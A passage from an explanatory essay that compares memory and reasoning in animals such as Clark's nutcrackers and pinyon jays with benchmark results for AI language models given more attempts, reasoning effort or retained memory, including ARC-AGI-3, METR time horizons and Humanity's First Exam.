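Clark's nutcracker, a North American member of the crow family, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds in several thousand places each autumn. It finds many of the seeds months later, sometimes under snow, which few people could do without a map.

Bastos and Taylor describe experiments comparing birds of the crow family that store food with others that don't. The birds that store food remembered locations better, but the two groups remembered colours about equally well.

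Nutcrackers also do worse than pinyon jays, a related species that lives in flocks of up to 500, on *reversal* tasks. In these tasks, a bird learns that one of two choices earns food, and then the researcher switches them. Pinyon jays adapted better whether the choices were colours or places, so a nutcracker's memory for places doesn't make it quicker to notice that a place has stopped being useful. Like the human memorisers in the previous section, nutcrackers have remarkable memories but aren't remarkable at everything else. Both cases are evidence only about long-term memory, not working memory.

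### From animals to stranger minds

Comparisons between animals depend on what the animals have in common. All the species in these experiments have neurons, and all of them want food, so researchers can use it as a reward. A human experimenter can also hide a grape at a pace that suits a lemur or a jay. The fastest flicker rate above is only about ten times the slowest, whereas the fast copy thinks a billion times faster than the slow copy.

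With those copies, the timing of the test becomes a contextual variable. If an experimenter waits five seconds between hiding the food and letting the fast copy search, the copy has to remember where the food is for 83 subjective minutes, so a test of self-control also tests long-term memory. The experimenter could still use Bitterman's method and repeat the test at many speeds to see whether the copy ever succeeds. For the slow copy, ten trials of one subjective minute each would take 19 years. For a forest or a biosphere, the experimenter would first have to establish that there was a single agent to test, and then find something that it wanted.

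The patterns found in animals may also not hold for other minds. Brain volume predicted scores fairly well among primates but not when researchers compared apes with crows, although both have brains made of neurons. There is even less reason to expect it to work for a mind made of something else. Counterexamples are more useful than these patterns because a single one refutes a universal claim. Octopuses behave flexibly despite their short lives, so flexible behavior does not require a long life, whatever other minds exist.

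In *Mapping Intelligence*, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues propose an atlas that would compare the profiles of people, other animals, artificial systems and groups. They note that few tests work across species, and fewer still across animals and machines. They illustrate the difficulty with two existing charts. The first places a wide variety of minds by subjective judgement. The second is based on measurements, but only of the children, chimpanzees and orangutans that Herrmann and colleagues tested.

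## Measurements of artificial systems given more time or memory

Researchers can give a language model, which is a program trained to produce text, a larger memory or ten times longer to think about a puzzle and see what changes, which they can't do with a raven or a chimpanzee. The model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so an experimenter can run the same model on the same questions with more thinking time, more attempts or more stored text.

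### Three changes to one model

Language models produce *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort roughly controls its length. Longer reasoning gives a model more steps of thought before it answers, just as higher speed does for the fast copy when a question has a deadline. Running the model on faster chips would deliver the same answers sooner without adding steps.

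When a model makes more attempts at a question, the total amount of thinking grows, as it does in a long life, but each attempt starts with no memory of the earlier ones. The result is more like a crowd of identical people who never talk to one another than like the long-lived copy.

More stored text gives a model more memory. Text the model can consult all at once works somewhat like working memory, while text it saves and looks up later is closer to long-term memory. The boundary is blurry because some models can consult an entire program's code at once.

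### More attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with repeated attempts at resolving a set of real faults and requests from software projects. One model resolved 15.9% of them with a single attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it resolved 56% at least once, more than the 43% that the best system of the time resolved in one attempt.

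If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them and 250 would have solved nearly all. Since 44% remained unsolved, the model must have had almost no chance on many of them. Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to pick out the successful one. Brown and colleagues point out that a computer can do this for code and formal proofs, but a person who wrote 250 business plans would still have to work out which was best.

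*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a much newer test by a team at Google, shows the same pattern. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered 68.7% correctly on a single try and 83.6% at least once in four tries. Four tries raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra only from 97.8% to 97.9%. It missed few questions, and it missed nearly all of those on every try.

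### More thinking time

Kelly and colleagues also varied reasoning effort. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with four versions of one problem, and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each. This standard is strict, since a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in only 85% of families.

The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which wrote an average of 29 reasoning tokens at low effort and 6,616 at high effort.

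| Kind of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

When the model did about 230 times as much working, it made almost no mistakes in mathematics, but its vision changed little. The pattern held across the 18 models in the main comparison. High effort raised scores by an average of 30 percentage points on logical deduction, which only two families tested, and by 2 points on counting objects in pictures.

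People had the opposite difficulties. They were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects and reading text in pictures among the easiest tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also showed consistent weaknesses in current models.

#### Whether the gap in vision is a limit of quality

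Extra thinking can't restore information that a mind never took in. If a short-sighted person can't read a distant sign, neither can a fast copy of that person with a thousand times as long to think about the blur. A model may have a similar problem when counting overlapping keys. Another model reviewed the wrong answers and classified 73% of them as errors of visual perception.

More time doesn't seem to remove this limit, but it may be a limit of vision more than of reasoning. Elephants had the same problem when they did badly on a test that required them to watch a person's hands. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, so a model couldn't enlarge part of a picture or mark the objects it had already counted. A test that allowed this would help separate poor vision from poor reasoning.

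Whatever its cause, the limit is specific to particular models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 83.7% on vision at low effort, higher than any other model at its highest effort, and used an average of 14 tokens of reasoning across the whole test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% at its highest effort, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%, so improving the model raised the score when more thinking time had not.

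Individual people answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, while the five best models averaged 96% to 98% on single tries at all versions, so the results don't establish that people are better at these questions overall. The comparison is rough because the researchers wrote the questions to make earlier models fail, and kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original version.

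### More memory

The clearest recent experiment on memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published earlier in 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard version, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, shortened if the game runs long.

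| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, the model loses its earlier reasoning after each move and has to rely on what it wrote down. More thinking then helps a good deal, perhaps because the model can work out again what it has lost. When it keeps its earlier reasoning, it scores almost full marks at every level of effort. So for this model and these games, memory mattered more than thinking time.

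On the games that the model solved both with and without its earlier reasoning, keeping that reasoning also made the runs about 3.7 times faster and cut token use by 49%. Measured speed can therefore depend on memory, because a mind that forgets its steps has to repeat them.

Oddly, when the model had only notes, it did worse at low effort than at no effort. The effort setting evidently changes more than the length of the working, perhaps including the quality of the notes. The experiment tested memory only within a single game, so it doesn't show what a model would gain by remembering for years.

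ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system, Tycho, that keeps one growing conversation per game. It scored 100% on the public games. It could also build a working model of each game to help it plan, so memory alone may not explain this score.

#### Counting actions instead of seconds

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes, such as moves or clicks. ARC Prize says Chollet's definition of intelligence inspired this choice, since each action gives the player more experience of the game. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, time spent thinking between actions doesn't count, so the fast copy, the slow copy and the ordinary human would all get the same score.

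The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that the score squares a system's efficiency relative to people, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human standard gets a quarter of the marks. It adds that people and machines aren't on the same scale. People "solved 100%" in the sense that at least one person finished each game, which doesn't measure how many actions they took.

ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

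People cost far less than the model. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The model's cheapest run cost $17,332, which would be about $128 per game even if it had covered all 135 games in ARC-AGI-3. These prices depend on wages and on what companies charge for computing, so they could change without any change in how well people or models think.

### Measuring tasks by human time

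METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a model's ability by its *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that the model would complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task, not how long the model can work.

METR records how long paid, experienced professionals take to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

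The time people need for a task serves here as a measure of its difficulty. If people need two hours, it counts as a two-hour task whether the model finishes it in ten minutes or ten hours, provided the model stays within the limits of the test. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a truly long task, the later steps depend on what the earlier ones revealed, as when someone finds a series of connected faults in a program. This definition excludes much of what a long-lived mind could do just by working for longer.

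In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

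A single time horizon can't describe a whole mind. METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because of poor perception. Horizons also rise unevenly with ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

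The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that such an error would hardly affect how quickly they double. The measure is therefore better for tracking how fast models are improving than for comparing a particular model with a person.

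Real work also tends to be messier than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Scoring an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues based the ten-part score described in the first section on tests that psychologists use on people. Full marks represent a well-educated adult. The newest model they scored was GPT-5, in 2025, so its total of 57 is several model generations out of date, but the distribution of its points is still instructive.

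GPT-5 got 3 of the 10 points for speed. It read, wrote and did simple arithmetic quickly, but was slow at tasks involving pictures or sound, and often answered slowly when it used extended thinking. It got 4 points for working memory, and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people hide the missing long-term storage by giving models very long texts to consult. They call this a "contortion" because it uses working memory in place of long-term memory and becomes impractical when a task builds up weeks of information.

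The test caps scores at the level of a well-educated adult, so if the ordinary human scores 100, the imagined fast, long-lived and large-memory copies also score 100. The slow copy scores at most 90, because it loses all the points for speed. It probably also loses some for retrieving memories, since that part of the test rewards quick answers too.

*From Checklists to Clusters* objects that when scores are added, high marks for speed can make up for a complete inability to store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) avoids this by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead. This reduces GPT-5's working memory score from 43.8 out of 100 to 1.9, because the model scored zero for remembering sounds. That seems too harsh for a mind that simply cannot hear. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total, which lets readers see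 such gaps without accepting either formula.

### How counting time changes a ranking

In *Humanity's First Exam*, one ranking of models depends on how much thinking they are allowed to do. The table shows three OpenAI models' scores on the strict standard and, in brackets, the average number of tokens each used for its working.

| Model | Highest effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% (204) | 74.3% (14) |
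| GPT-6.2 Sol | 86.9% (274) | 68.7% (15) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% (382) | 80.9% (65) |

GPT-6 Astra comes last when there is no limit on thinking, but first if a buyer needs quick answers and allows an average of at most 100 tokens, since only the low-effort results qualify. The margins of error are about four to seven points either way, so some of these rankings could be due to chance. But GPT-6.2 Astra clearly doesn't keep its 9-point lead at the low-effort setting.

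Settings with the same name can also use different numbers of tokens in different models. At low effort, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 74.3%, but Neon used 787 tokens, more than Astra used at its highest setting. Neon's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is better at answering without much thought. The token comparison is approximate because different companies count tokens differently. The time and computing power needed for each token also vary between models, so a token count can't serve as a common count of steps for different minds.

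### Tasks that no human can do

All four of these tests depend on what people can do. *Humanity's First Exam* kept only families whose original question most people had solved, and ARC-AGI-3 uses only games that people had completed. Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure ability beyond the level of a well-educated adult. METR can estimate how long a task would take people, but the estimate means little if no one could ever finish the task.

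These tests can therefore show that a model does human tasks faster, more cheaply or in fewer moves. But once two minds both get full marks, the tests can't distinguish one that only thinks faster than a human from one that thinks better, just as the cylinder task couldn't distinguish chimpanzees from ravens.

Models have already gone beyond problems that people had solved. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Mathematicians completed the proof with AI in November 2026. People might have proved it without AI given a few more centuries, so even this success could have come from speed, quality or both.

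Problems of this kind could still help separate the two, because a computer can check a proof that no person has found. A researcher could give one fixed model more and more thinking time on a set of unsolved problems and record how many it solves. If the number stopped rising and a newer model then solved more with less thinking time, extra time would be a poor explanation for its success.
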